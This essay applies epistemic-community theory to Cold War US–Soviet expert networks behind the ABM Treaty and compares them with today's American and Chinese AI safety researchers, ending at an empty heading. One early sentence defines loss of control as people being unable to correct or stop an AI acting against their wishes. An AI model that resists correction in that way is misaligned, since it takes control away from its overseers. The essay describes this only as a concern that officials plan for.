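# Epistemic communities between rival states: Cold War arms-control experts and today's AI safety researchers

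## What an epistemic community is

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to such networks when they face a problem they do not understand well enough to know what they want. The standard account in international relations is by the political scientist Peter Haas, whose *Introduction* (1992) opens a volume of case studies. One of these, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), examines nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. The question now arises whether American and Chinese researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) form such a community.

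During the 1950s, leaders in Washington and Moscow had to prepare for a war in which both sides would use nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever fought such a war, so they had no experience to learn from, yet they came to hold quite definite views about what might set one off and what might prevent it. Adler traced those views to causal theories, abstract propositions and models that an American epistemic community had developed. These were influential because they looked scientific and technical. He argued that the American community's ideas then spread to Soviet experts, not that a single community included experts from both countries from the start.

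Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Officials in both Washington and Beijing who worry about this are planning for something they have never experienced, and they get much of what they believe about it from specialists.

### Haas's four tests

Haas required a network to meet four criteria to count as an epistemic community. Keynesian economists, whom he offered as a possible example, illustrate each one.

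Members of an epistemic community must share values that give them a reason to act. Keynesians, for example, think mass unemployment is an evil and that governments ought to prevent it. Members must also share causal beliefs. Keynesians hold that unemployment persists when total spending in the economy is too low, so public spending or a tax cut can reduce it. Members need common standards of validity, meaning they agree on what would settle an argument. Keynesians give more weight to figures on output and employment, interpreted with a model of total spending, than to a banker's instinct about sound money. Finally, members must have a common policy enterprise. For Keynesians, this is using government budgets to keep employment high.

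The tests can come apart. An economist who accepts the Keynesian model but thinks unemployment is none of the state's business shares the causal belief and lacks the value. A trade unionist who wants full employment and has no view about how budgets affect it has the value and lacks the causal belief. Haas used such differences to sort experts from their neighbours in politics:

| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Agreed body of knowledge | Common interests |
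|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No | No |

Economics as a whole is therefore a profession, while the Keynesians within it may be an epistemic community. Experts and campaigners are harder to tell apart from outside, since both want something from government and both cite evidence. In M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same volume, all the types took part in one debate: scientists who studied whales, managers of the whaling industry, and environmentalists who lobbied against it. Haas distinguishes the scientists by how they would respond to contrary evidence. They would withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs ran into serious anomalies, while an interest group would carry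 on and look for better arguments.

This standard is demanding, and perhaps few experts meet it. Haas did have some evidence that people sometimes behave this way. Atmospheric scientists employed by a company stood by their findings about the ozone layer, against the company's immediate economic needs. He also noted that an epistemic community can have allies who are not members. Several groups of natural scientists sided with an ecological epistemic community in the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, though they shared only some of its beliefs. Similarly, a long list of signatures on a petition is weak evidence that an epistemic community exists, because people can sign for different reasons.

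Members need not be natural scientists, come from one discipline, or be right. Haas said he was concerned with the political influence of experts rather than whether their advice was right, and later critics have tried to correct for that choice.

### From uncertainty to institutions

The theory explains influence by a chain with three links, which Haas called uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

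Uncertainty creates demand for expert advice, especially where a state's success depends on other states' choices and nobody can estimate more than part of what an action will lead to. Leaders in that position need an explanation of how a process works and what will happen if they interfere with it, not just raw data or guesses about an opponent's intentions. They often do not notice this need until a crisis, a failed policy, or sometimes a finding by the experts themselves reveals it.

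Experts then interpret the problem for leaders. They explain what causes what and which options would fail, which narrows the choices leaders consider. They may also change what leaders think their country's interest is. This second effect makes the theory interesting, because if leaders already knew what they wanted, experts would only work out the details.

Haas admitted that leaders often ask for advice because they want cover for a decision they have already made, or someone to blame if it goes wrong. He drew on two bodies of research that disagree about when leaders defer to experts. Scholars of organisations expect leaders to defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect them to defer only when the advice serves ends they already had. Against the political view, Haas argued that leaders facing real uncertainty may not know which course serves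 their political ends, and that experts called in for show sometimes move policy further than anyone intended.

The last link is institutionalisation. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and advisory bodies, and their view of the problem becomes part of these organisations' routine work. Large organisations seldom reopen old choices unless a new crisis forces them to, so the view can outlast the conditions that led to its adoption. It can also spread to other countries, either because leaders persuaded by the experts press the policy on other states or because experts in several countries urge it on their own governments.

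In Haas's summary, how far states' behaviour reflects what experts prefer depends strongly on the distribution of power among states. He cited G. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which suggested that experts could agree only in areas away from political turmoil. Nuclear weapons were never such an area, which makes them a hard case for the theory.

Expert influence is easy to claim after the event, and Haas set out how a scholar should demonstrate it. Scholars have to identify the community's members and establish their beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews. They must then trace the members' dealings with decision makers and show which other credible outcomes their influence prevented. A robust study also compares countries where the community was active with countries where it was not. That comparison is difficult in the nuclear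 case, because there was only one pair of superpowers.

### The ozone layer as an easier case

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, were releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 researchers reported large ozone losses over Antarctica. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than thirty-five interviews and on United Nations and State Department files, follows a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers through these years. The community was transnational, unlike the national ones in Adler's case. Its members gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them draw up rules. They persuaded individuals and gained control of some decision-making channels. Their most important success was with the United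 States government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because a change in policy by those two altered the situation for every other government and firm. States agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in 1990 ninety-three countries agreed on a ban. The science was uncertain, because the models projected ozone levels a century ahead and were extremely sensitive to assumptions about emissions. If CFC use grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent, the projected harm to public health rose by 90 percent. But scientists could measure the ozone over Antarctica, whereas they had no comparable way to check a theory of how nuclear wars begin.

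### The nuclear vocabulary

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. The threat works only if the attacker expects retaliation even after a surprise attack, which strategists call a first strike. Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive a first strike, for instance in submarines at sea, and a country with a small force that would survive may be safer than one with a large force that would not. When both sides' forces can survive, neither gains by shooting first. When a force is vulnerable, its owner has a reason to use it early in a crisis, and the opponent, knowing this, has a reason to act even earlier.

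This reasoning implies that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, defences meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, can be dangerous. In an invented example, each side has 1,000 missiles, and a first strike would destroy 900 of the other side's. The remaining 100 can still wreck the attacker's cities, so deterrence holds. If one side then builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it would be nearly useless against an attack by 1,000 but might stop all of the 100 left after a first strike. Its owner may sincerely regard it as a shield, but the other side sees a country that could strike first and escape the consequences, so it builds more missiles to be safe. Seeing this danger takes a causal theory, because most people first assume that a weapon which only destroys other weapons must be harmless. The ABM Treaty of 1972, by which the two superpowers limited such defences, fits the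 theory better than it fits that assumption.

The same theory separates arms control from disarmament. Disarmament reduces or abolishes weapons, while arms control sets limits that make weapons less likely to be used and may leave their number unchanged. The most widely used definition, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They started from the interest that enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. In a Cold War paper later reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) described "military collaboration with potential enemies" as a vast field that talk of disarmament had kept people from exploring. *The Future of Arms Control* adds that such collaboration might not reduce the level of armament.

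People who feared nuclear war disagreed about how to prevent it. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, most arms controllers wanted to strengthen deterrence and only occasionally sought arms cuts, while committed disarmers dismissed arms control as a chimera and held out for general and complete disarmament. By Haas's tests, this disagreement made them separate camps despite their shared fear.

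### Shared belief and common knowledge

Even if experts on both sides accept the argument against missile defence and convince their leaders, the two governments' shared belief may achieve very little.

Philosophers distinguish mutual knowledge, where everyone in a group knows something, from common knowledge, where each also knows that the others know it, knows that they know this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. If a student then says it aloud, they all learn that the others know it too, and it becomes common knowledge.

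Missile defence has the same structure. American leaders may be convinced that defences are dangerous and still expect Soviet leaders to think them sensible. They will then expect a Soviet defence and build missiles to overcome it. Soviet leaders who privately share the American view will see those missiles and have to guess why they were built. Even if American leaders find out what Soviet leaders think, the Soviet side has to know that they have found out before it can count on American restraint. Real governments cannot achieve an endless series of such knowledge about each other's knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists have worked out weaker versions of common knowledge for cases where the strict version seems impossible. A few levels may be enough in practice. Arms control needs an intersubjective understanding, a way of seeing the problem that both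 sides share and rely on in dealing with each other.

A statement by American and Soviet physicists shows American leaders what those physicists think, but not whether the Soviet leadership has read it, believes it or would act on it. Public treaties are better evidence of this, for a reason given in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009). Morrow argues that rules hold between states when each side's conduct is the best response to the other's and all of them expect one another to follow the same rules. That shared expectation can grow out of long dealings, but open negotiation and formal ratification help confirm what the understanding is and who holds it.

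Morrow adds that a shared understanding will fail if the parties do not want to act on it. David Hume gives an example, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help or much of the crop will rot. The farmer whose corn ripens later realises that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing more to gain from her and will not help her in return. Because the farmers understand each other, neither helps the other and both lose corn.

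Whether the superpowers were in the farmers' position depended on what their leaders believed about missile defence. If a country gains a lasting advantage by building a defence while its rival abstains, each side will want to build whatever the other does, and better mutual understanding will not stop them. If the rival can always answer with more missiles at lower cost, the builder ends up poorer and no safer, so each side does best to hold back as long as the other does. Experts who persuaded leaders to give up the first belief for the second would have changed what those leaders took their interests to be. Adler and his critics disagree about whether that happened or whether leaders had their own reasons to sign.

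### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call official negotiations Track I. The negotiators have instructions and can commit their governments. In Track II dialogue, which is unofficial, experts or former officials of rival states meet and speak for themselves. The best-known Cold War example is Pugwash, a series of conferences begun in 1957 at which scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons.

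Track II fits the early steps in Haas's chain. He thought that national communities could become transnational over time through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact, and that members need not meet formally. He cited Diana Crane's study of international scientific groups, which found that members' shared causal beliefs did more to determine outcomes than the organisations they worked through. An epistemic community can therefore exist with few meetings, and a series of meetings does not prove that one exists.

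Participants in Track II can try out an idea that no official could yet propose, because nobody has to answer for it afterwards. But a government can freely disown whatever they agree on, and the rival government knows this, so neither side can rely on the idea until somebody takes it up in Track I. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where leading Chinese and Western AI scientists meet, are Track II in this sense, and the statements their participants sign bind neither the US nor the Chinese government.

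## Adler and Haas: how American ideas of arms control reached Moscow

Adler argued that the American government based its negotiations with Moscow on the arms controllers' theory, and that Soviet experts and officials then accepted enough of it for the two governments to sign the ABM Treaty. In *The emergence of cooperation*, he calls the American experts' expectations the seed of the agreement. He therefore has to explain both how the experts won over their own government and how their ideas entered a rival state where the experts had no standing.

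### Five stages

Adler divided this history into five stages, taking part of the scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described the growth of science as a kind of evolution. In the first stage, variation, rival ideas about a problem compete. In innovation, experts combine some of them into a doctrine that a government could act on. In political selection, a government takes up some expert ideas and leaves others. In diffusion, the chosen ideas spread to experts or officials in another country. In the last stage, effective modification, the governments whose conduct matters most change what they do.

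Adler and Haas concluded the 1992 volume with *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, which appeared in Spanish as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (2009). They propose a testable hypothesis that the more influence an epistemic community gains over its own government, the more likely that government is to use its power abroad to promote the community's ideas.

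In the nuclear case, timing provides another test. If Soviet leaders learned the argument against missile defence from Americans, we would expect them to have rejected it before the contacts and accepted it afterwards. We would also expect the first Soviets to change their minds to be people who had met the Americans.

### Rival theories of nuclear war

In 1946 two American books drew opposite lessons from the atomic bomb. Bernard Brodie wrote that the American military establishment had existed to win wars and that from then on "its chief purpose must be to avert them". William Borden expected the bomb to reinforce some of the oldest elements of strategy. He thought nuclear powers would spare each other's cities and fire at military installations, so a country could fight a nuclear war and win it. Adler sees two communities of experts behind these positions, one trying to make nuclear war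 less likely and the other preparing to fight it. Smaller groups wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or hand them to a world government.

The scientists came to oppose defence only later. In the early 1950s twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined Project Charles, a study which concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should begin promptly. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, changed his mind while staff director of the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences. He later wrote that the study had convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. As long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts, enormous numbers would die however large the defence.

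At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, the mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter led studies of what a surprise attack would do to American bombers and later to American missiles. His team found that these forces would be easy to destroy on the ground. Wohlstetter proposed protecting the weapons so that enough would survive to retaliate. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the vulnerability of forces became almost an obsession at RAND. The economists there also used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

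The two groups differed in temperament and often in politics. Adler describes the arms control community as several factions with common ground against their rivals, a looser body than one might expect from Haas's definition.

### How the doctrine took shape

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its first eighteen members included Wiesner, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, and the physicists Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and Herbert York. Eisenhower was ready to listen to them. He had said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

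In November 1958, experts from the two blocs met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference. William Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defense, led the Americans. The Western side brought technical papers on how to detect preparations for an attack, but the Eastern side wanted to discuss political measures in Europe, such as keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. According to Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist who later studied the conference, the Westerners often said that they expected to convince the Easterners by logical argument. They failed, and the conference ended in December without an agreement.

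The failed Geneva conference is useful to Adler in two ways. American scientists and strategists had to prepare for it by thinking together about surprise attack as a danger to both sides. The conference also provides a baseline for measuring later change, since the Soviet delegation in 1958 would not discuss the problem in American terms. This baseline is imperfect because delegates speak under instructions and may privately believe something else.

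Colin Gray, a strategist and critic of arms control, dated the invention of the doctrine to 1958–60. It was in print by the autumn of 1960, when *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published a special issue on arms control. An enlarged book edition followed in early 1961. Unexpectedly for such a specialised work, it sold out its printing of 20,000 copies and was reprinted.

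The doctrine's reasoning about vulnerable forces applied to both sides, so Soviet weapons that were easy to destroy also endangered the United States. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reports that most senior officers found this odd, because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities. No war had tested the doctrine, and critics later called nuclear strategy an "imaginary" science.

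Arms control could nevertheless attract people who disagreed about much else. Some scientists who preferred disarmament accepted it as a temporary measure. Adler and Haas describe it as a compromise between doves who wanted general disarmament and hawks who wanted military superiority, and they think such compromises spread more easily in politics than purer ideas do.

### Washington takes up the idea

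John F. Kennedy brought many of the community's members and allies into government in 1961. Wiesner became the president's science adviser. The economist Carl Kaysen joined the White House staff and became deputy to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Former RAND analysts moved into the Pentagon, and the electrical engineer Jack Ruina took over the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which was studying missile defence. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, with Foster as its first director. This is an example of what Haas calls institutionalisation, because people who held the theory now wrote memoranda and prepared budgets.

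Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, was the most important person they persuaded. He had come from the Ford Motor Company, and as late as June 1962 he said publicly that a nuclear war should be fought against military targets, not cities, which is close to what Borden had predicted. On missile defence, the scientists argued that an attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, a claim McNamara could check with figures. He came to speak of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, meaning that once a weapon system works, there is pressure to build far more of it than anyone needs.

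In October 1964 Wiesner and York took the case to the public in *Scientific American*, arguing that the United States was growing both stronger and less secure, and that technology offered no solution. Paul Nitze, a veteran official who wanted a stronger nuclear force, called the article "an example of dirty pool". In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked his past and present science advisers, in the presence of McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one. By York's account, the scientists answered no to both questions.

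Johnson did not simply follow this advice. The Soviet Union had paraded an interceptor missile in November 1964, and Congress and the Joint Chiefs wanted an answer to it. The experts had persuaded McNamara, the secretary of defense, and most of his September 1967 speech explained why a large defence against the Soviet Union would be a mistake. But he ended the speech by announcing Sentinel, a light defence against China with fifteen sites in the continental United States, one in Hawaii and one in Alaska.

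In March 1969 Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect missile silos. The change owed something to the arms controllers' theory that defending cities threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, while defending silos protects one's own. That same month Schelling told a House committee that concern for the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and for designing agreements with Moscow. His testimony describes what Adler means by political selection, since officials who disagreed about Safeguard now argued in the community's terms.

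The scientists still opposed Safeguard, and senators listened to them. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about ninety percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence were against it. Michael Brenner, a political scientist who studied the hearings, thought they mainly weakened the simple belief that more arms meant more security. Witnesses separated the questions that science could answer from those that depended on judgement, and explained what would follow if the system went ahead. In August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50–50 tie, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote against it.

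It is hard to say how much the scientists influenced that vote. Residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle had objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, and many senators had turned against military projects because of the war in Vietnam. The scientists gave these senators respectable technical reasons for a vote some of them already wanted to cast. But no president could now expect Congress to pay for a defence of the whole country, and Nixon's negotiators knew this when they went to the talks with Moscow.

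### The hotline

A smaller case shows that a proposal can go unused at first. Before 1962, Schelling and others had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow so that each government could quickly find out in a crisis whether an incident was accidental. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, campaigned for one from 1960. Officials discussed the proposal but did not build the line then.

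During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to send, translate and deliver. Khrushchev had his final message read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up a teletype link in June 1963.

Adler reconstructed this story from interviews and from a book on crisis control by the negotiation scholar William Ury. It fits Adler and Haas's evolutionary account, in which a rejected idea can be revived when conditions change. The experts had the proposal ready, and the crisis determined when it was adopted. But two leaders who had just spent hours waiting for telegrams might well have thought of a direct line without any help. A limit on missile defence is much less obvious, so it is a better test of whether experts changed anyone's mind.

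### What Soviet experts heard before 1964

*Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) is the fullest document of the time on the unofficial contacts. Donald Brennan, who had edited the book version of the *Daedalus* issue, drafted this private memorandum immediately after two Pugwash conferences in England in August and September 1962. General Nikolai Talensky, who wrote on military affairs in Moscow, told Brennan's working group that people in the Soviet Union had taken very seriously the American theories about protecting strategic weapons by making them mobile, and that the Soviet Union now had many mobile strategic weapons.

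Brennan saw that Talensky might have said this for American officials to hear, and that it might be false. But Talensky could not read English, so either somebody had translated the American writing on strategy or colleagues who had read it were discussing it with him. Either way, the ideas were circulating in Moscow by some route Brennan could not see.

Brennan also tried out an argument on several Soviet participants. Soviet negotiators had long objected that foreign inspectors would discover where the missiles were and so help an attacker. Brennan answered that the missiles could be mobile and the inspectors' reports delayed. If a missile could move well outside the blast radius of an attacking weapon before the report arrived, the report would be useless for targeting but would still show how many missiles there were. Talensky did not seem to follow, nor did the physicist Igor Tamm or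 Vasily Emelyanov, who had until recently headed the Soviet atomic energy committee. Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, missed the point at first but understood it when Brennan explained it again in London. He asked good questions, said the idea was ingenious but not very important, and took Brennan's sketches home in his pocket.

Adler's account requires that some Soviet experts could judge an American argument by the standards Americans used. Brennan had found one such expert over two conferences, and wrote that he had never met a better Soviet participant on questions of substance.

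Soviet officials also restricted the circulation of writing on arms control. Brennan sat on the board of a planned East–West journal on the subject. The Soviet members seemed to want the journal, but in London they told the others that there could be no Russian-language edition for free circulation in the Soviet Union, at least at first. They could distribute some copies of the English edition in a controlled way. Brennan guessed that somebody in Moscow had realised that the state might have to print papers on very sensitive matters without being able to veto them.

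Adler calls Pugwash a switchboard, by which he meant that it connected people who had worked out their ideas elsewhere. In one case described in the notes, the unofficial conference passed on the words of the American government. That August Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, took Soviet security worries unusually seriously in a speech on arms control. An official in McNamara's office sent copies to London by air mail, and Brennan and the economist Wassily Leontief handed them to most of the Soviet participants who spoke English. One of these participants said he agreed with at least sixty percent of the speech and promised to have it translated.

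In its July 1964 newsletter, Pugwash (1964) claimed there was little doubt that its discussions had inspired a proposal that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made at the United Nations in 1962. Gromyko suggested that each superpower keep a small deterrent force during an intermediate stage of disarmament. The newsletter is a contemporary source, but Pugwash had an interest in claiming influence. Gromyko's proposal would also have let both countries keep some anti-missile missiles, so even if he drew on Western experts' ideas, he had not adopted their case against missile defence.

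### The idea reaches Moscow in 1964

In January 1964 Americans made the case to Soviet listeners for limiting missile defence on three occasions. On 16 January Foster had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, as quoted in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), Foster argued that both nations could give up large ABM systems, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. On 21 January Johnson proposed to the disarmament conference in Geneva a freeze on offensive and defensive strategic missiles. The third occasion was the Pugwash meeting at Udaipur in India, from 27 January to 1 February.

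The conference proceedings contain a paper by Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, "Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race", which records what the Americans argued and when. The only accounts of the Soviet delegation's response are from memory, and they differ. York, who heard the story from others, wrote that when Ruina proposed limiting defences, a Soviet delegate thought the translator must have made a mistake and that Ruina must have meant offensive weapons.

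Gell-Mann told it differently in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, an interview recorded in 1997. The Americans had given the Soviet delegation the paper in advance as a courtesy. At breakfast the next morning, the delegation's leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, called the paper "completely crazy". He said that people in Moscow came up to him every day and begged Soviet scientists to protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that the Soviet government would not get a single vote at the next election if it left people undefended.

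Gell-Mann named Kaysen as a third presenter, but the printed paper has two authors, so at least one detail in his version may be wrong. The stories need not conflict, since a delegate may have suspected the translator on first hearing the idea and Millionshchikov may have objected after reading the text overnight. In both stories the idea sounded absurd to a Soviet scientist, as one would expect if it was new to him. But Foster had already raised it with Dobrynin eleven days before the conference opened. Some people in Moscow may therefore have known about it before Millionshchikov did, and he can hardly have meant the remark about the election seriously.

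That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. He recalled in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that Millionshchikov, who did not work on particle physics and had no role at the meeting, searched the cafeteria for him. Millionshchikov reminded Gell-Mann of the paper and of what he had said about it, told him "Well, it's not so crazy", and left. Gell-Mann believed that Millionshchikov had made the trip to deliver that message.

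If the story is accurate, it is the best single piece of evidence for Adler's account of diffusion, because it describes a senior Soviet scientist changing his position within months of hearing the American argument. But it rests on one man's memory after thirty-three years. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, from the same series of interviews, Gell-Mann dated the 1967 Glassboro summit to 1965.

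The talks became more regular in 1965, when the Soviet-American Disarmament Studies Group, organised on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, began to meet. It continued for ten years. Americans and Russians had been planning a joint study group since a Pugwash conference in Moscow at the end of 1960, and according to Brennan, the Soviet committee told the Americans in 1962 that it was ready and waiting for them. Unlike delegates at a large conference, who hear an argument once, members of a small group that meets for a decade can return to it after trying it on colleagues at home.

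One of those colleagues, Anushavan Arzumanian, directed Moscow's Institute of World Economy and International Relations, which advised the Soviet leadership. He was active in Pugwash, according to his obituary in its newsletter (Pugwash, 1965). Another, Nikolai Inozemtsev, who later succeeded him as director, attended the Cambridge conference that Brennan described. There was therefore at least a route from the conferences to Soviet policymakers.

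For the last step, from Soviet scientists to their government, Adler relies on Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked with Soviet scientists on arms control. Von Hippel (1989) wrote in *Arms Control Physics* that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government to limit missile defences. To confirm this, a historian would want Soviet papers, such as a memorandum from one of the two men or the minutes of a meeting where somebody repeated their argument. Adler's notes here cite York's memoir, essays by von Hippel and Doty, Western studies of Soviet military writing, and a personal communication from Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet analyst. These sources make the route plausible, but they do not show that a decision maker changed his mind because of what a scientist told him.

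### From Glassboro to the treaty

In public the Soviet government held out for another four years. N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* reported that in March 1964 the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, attacked the American freeze as an excuse to build up shorter-range weapons. He also raised the disarmer's objection to arms control, complaining that the freeze would leave enormous stockpiles untouched. In October 1964 Talensky published an article in Moscow defending anti-missile systems as purely defensive and good for peace. He had attended Pugwash regularly and listened to the Americans for years, but they had not convinced him.

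At Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on defences. Kosygin refused somewhat heatedly, saying that defensive weapons saved lives and that the trouble came from offensive ones. Three years after Udaipur and Dubna, either Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had not yet persuaded the leadership, or Kosygin was keeping to an official position that others in Moscow had begun to doubt.

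The Soviet position changed on 27 June 1968, when Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive strategic weapons, including anti-missile systems. The US Senate had voted three days earlier to go ahead with the Sentinel anti-missile system, and that vote may have influenced Soviet leaders more than any conference paper did. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, which opened in November 1969.

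Adler has some evidence that Soviet thinking had begun to change earlier. In 1963 Herbert Dinerstein and two colleagues at RAND saw no sign that the technical approach to arms control interested Soviet military planners. James Dougherty, writing ten years later, thought that Soviet leaders had begun to take Western ideas more seriously after the Cuban crisis. Christopher Bluth, a specialist on Soviet doctrine, pointed to a flurry of Soviet articles in 1964 and 1965 about a possible change in military doctrine. Adler can link these dates to the first serious contacts, but they also fit the fall of Khrushchev in October 1964 and the growth of the Soviet missile force, so we can't tell from the timing which of these caused the change.

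The ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, banned either country from defending its whole territory against missiles. It allowed each side two sites with no more than a hundred interceptors apiece. Each country had legally agreed to leave most of its own people exposed to the other's missiles, as the American theory recommended, although the idea had sounded crazy at breakfast in Udaipur.

Besides the theory, Adler lists other reasons why Soviet leaders signed the treaty: the American lead in technology, the arrival of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the wish to secure the Soviet Union's new equality with the United States, better relations with the West, and savings for the civilian economy. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the treaty's makers pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time.

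He can allow all this because he distinguishes shared goals from shared rules of conduct. The superpowers went on competing for influence and building better offensive missiles. They needed only to agree that certain moves, such as building a national missile defence, would make war more likely, and to expect each other to avoid them. Enemies can have this kind of intersubjective understanding.

The distinction makes Adler's claim more believable and harder to test. Soviet leaders could accept the rule to save money, so their signature does not show that they accepted the reasoning behind it. Evidence that Soviets accepted the reasoning has to come from what their experts wrote and said. Adler argued that the American community gained adherents in the Soviet Union. Adler and Haas went a little further, saying that Soviet experts, following American ideas, formed their own epistemic community.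 The word "adherents" seems fair for Artsimovich, who reasoned through problems as the Americans did, and for Millionshchikov, if Gell-Mann remembered correctly. A community in Haas's sense needs more people than that and a policy aim that its members can pursue with their own government.

### What Adler and Haas concluded together

Adler and Haas credit the American community, and the Soviet one that followed it, with convincing leaders on both sides that they shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war, and with reviving interest in arms control. They also credit the experts with basic details of the ABM Treaty. But neither state came to pursue general disarmament as an interest. Adler used five steps, while Adler and Haas use four (innovation, diffusion, selection and persistence) and put diffusion before selection. The order matters in the Soviet case because ideas had to reach Soviet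 experts before any Soviet leader could select them. Selection therefore happened twice, first in Washington and then in Moscow, and far more evidence survives of the selection in Washington.

Adler and Haas write that experts create reality, though not as they would wish. In their account, experts can frame an unfamiliar subject for leaders and help define what those leaders want. Leaders who already know the subject tend to choose advisers whose ideas suit their existing agenda, and these advisers do more to justify and develop a policy than to choose it. McNamara in 1961 resembles the first kind of leader, and most senators in 1969 resemble the second.

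Circumstances helped too. After Sputnik, American leaders looked for advice, and the Cuban crisis demonstrated what the experts had begun to argue in theory. Adler and Haas concede that strategic parity, the rough equality of the two nuclear forces by the end of the 1960s, made it easier for both governments to accept arms control. That leaves room to argue that parity was the main reason they accepted it.

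Adler and Haas add that an expert community that is powerful in only one country has only as much influence abroad as that country has. In the 1960s the United States had a great deal. Adler accepted that the spread of the ideas was somewhat hegemonic, because the American community had started from its own conception of American security. He and Haas deny that such experts merely spoke for their government, and the scientists' campaign against Safeguard, a programme of the sitting president, supports them. Adler and Haas also list Pugwash's influence among the subjects that scholars had still to trace, so it was still partly unclear how the ideas had reached Moscow.

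Adler and Haas's boldest claim is that once a government has built institutions around an expert idea, it cannot easily go back, much as birds whose skeletons have adapted to flight cannot return to an earlier form. By 1992 they thought that policymakers took arms control for granted, like diplomacy. Soviet conduct gave them some support. An earlier Soviet government had refused to limit missile defences at Glassboro. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) records that when Moscow signed START I, a treaty reducing strategic offensive weapons, in 1991, it declared that the treaty could last only if the ABM Treaty's limit on defences held, although it also had reason to fear American technology.

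The American record is worse for the claim. Burr (2001) wrote in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that by November 2001 the George W. Bush administration was determined to dispose of the treaty's strict limits. The idea had been law for thirty years when the United States, where it began, withdrew in June 2002.

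## The view that access to leaders decides which experts matter

Soviet scientists heard the American case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in 1964, but their premier still rejected it in 1967. Adler's account explains how the idea reached Moscow better than it explains the delay. Soon after him, the political scientists Thomas Risse-Kappen (later Thomas Risse), Matthew Evangelista and Jeffrey Checkel asked why the same ideas influence some governments and not others. They agreed with Adler that experts with foreign contacts can change a state's policy, but thought that whether they do depends on the state's domestic structure, meaning how centralised it is and how outsiders reach its decision-makers.

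### The access paradox

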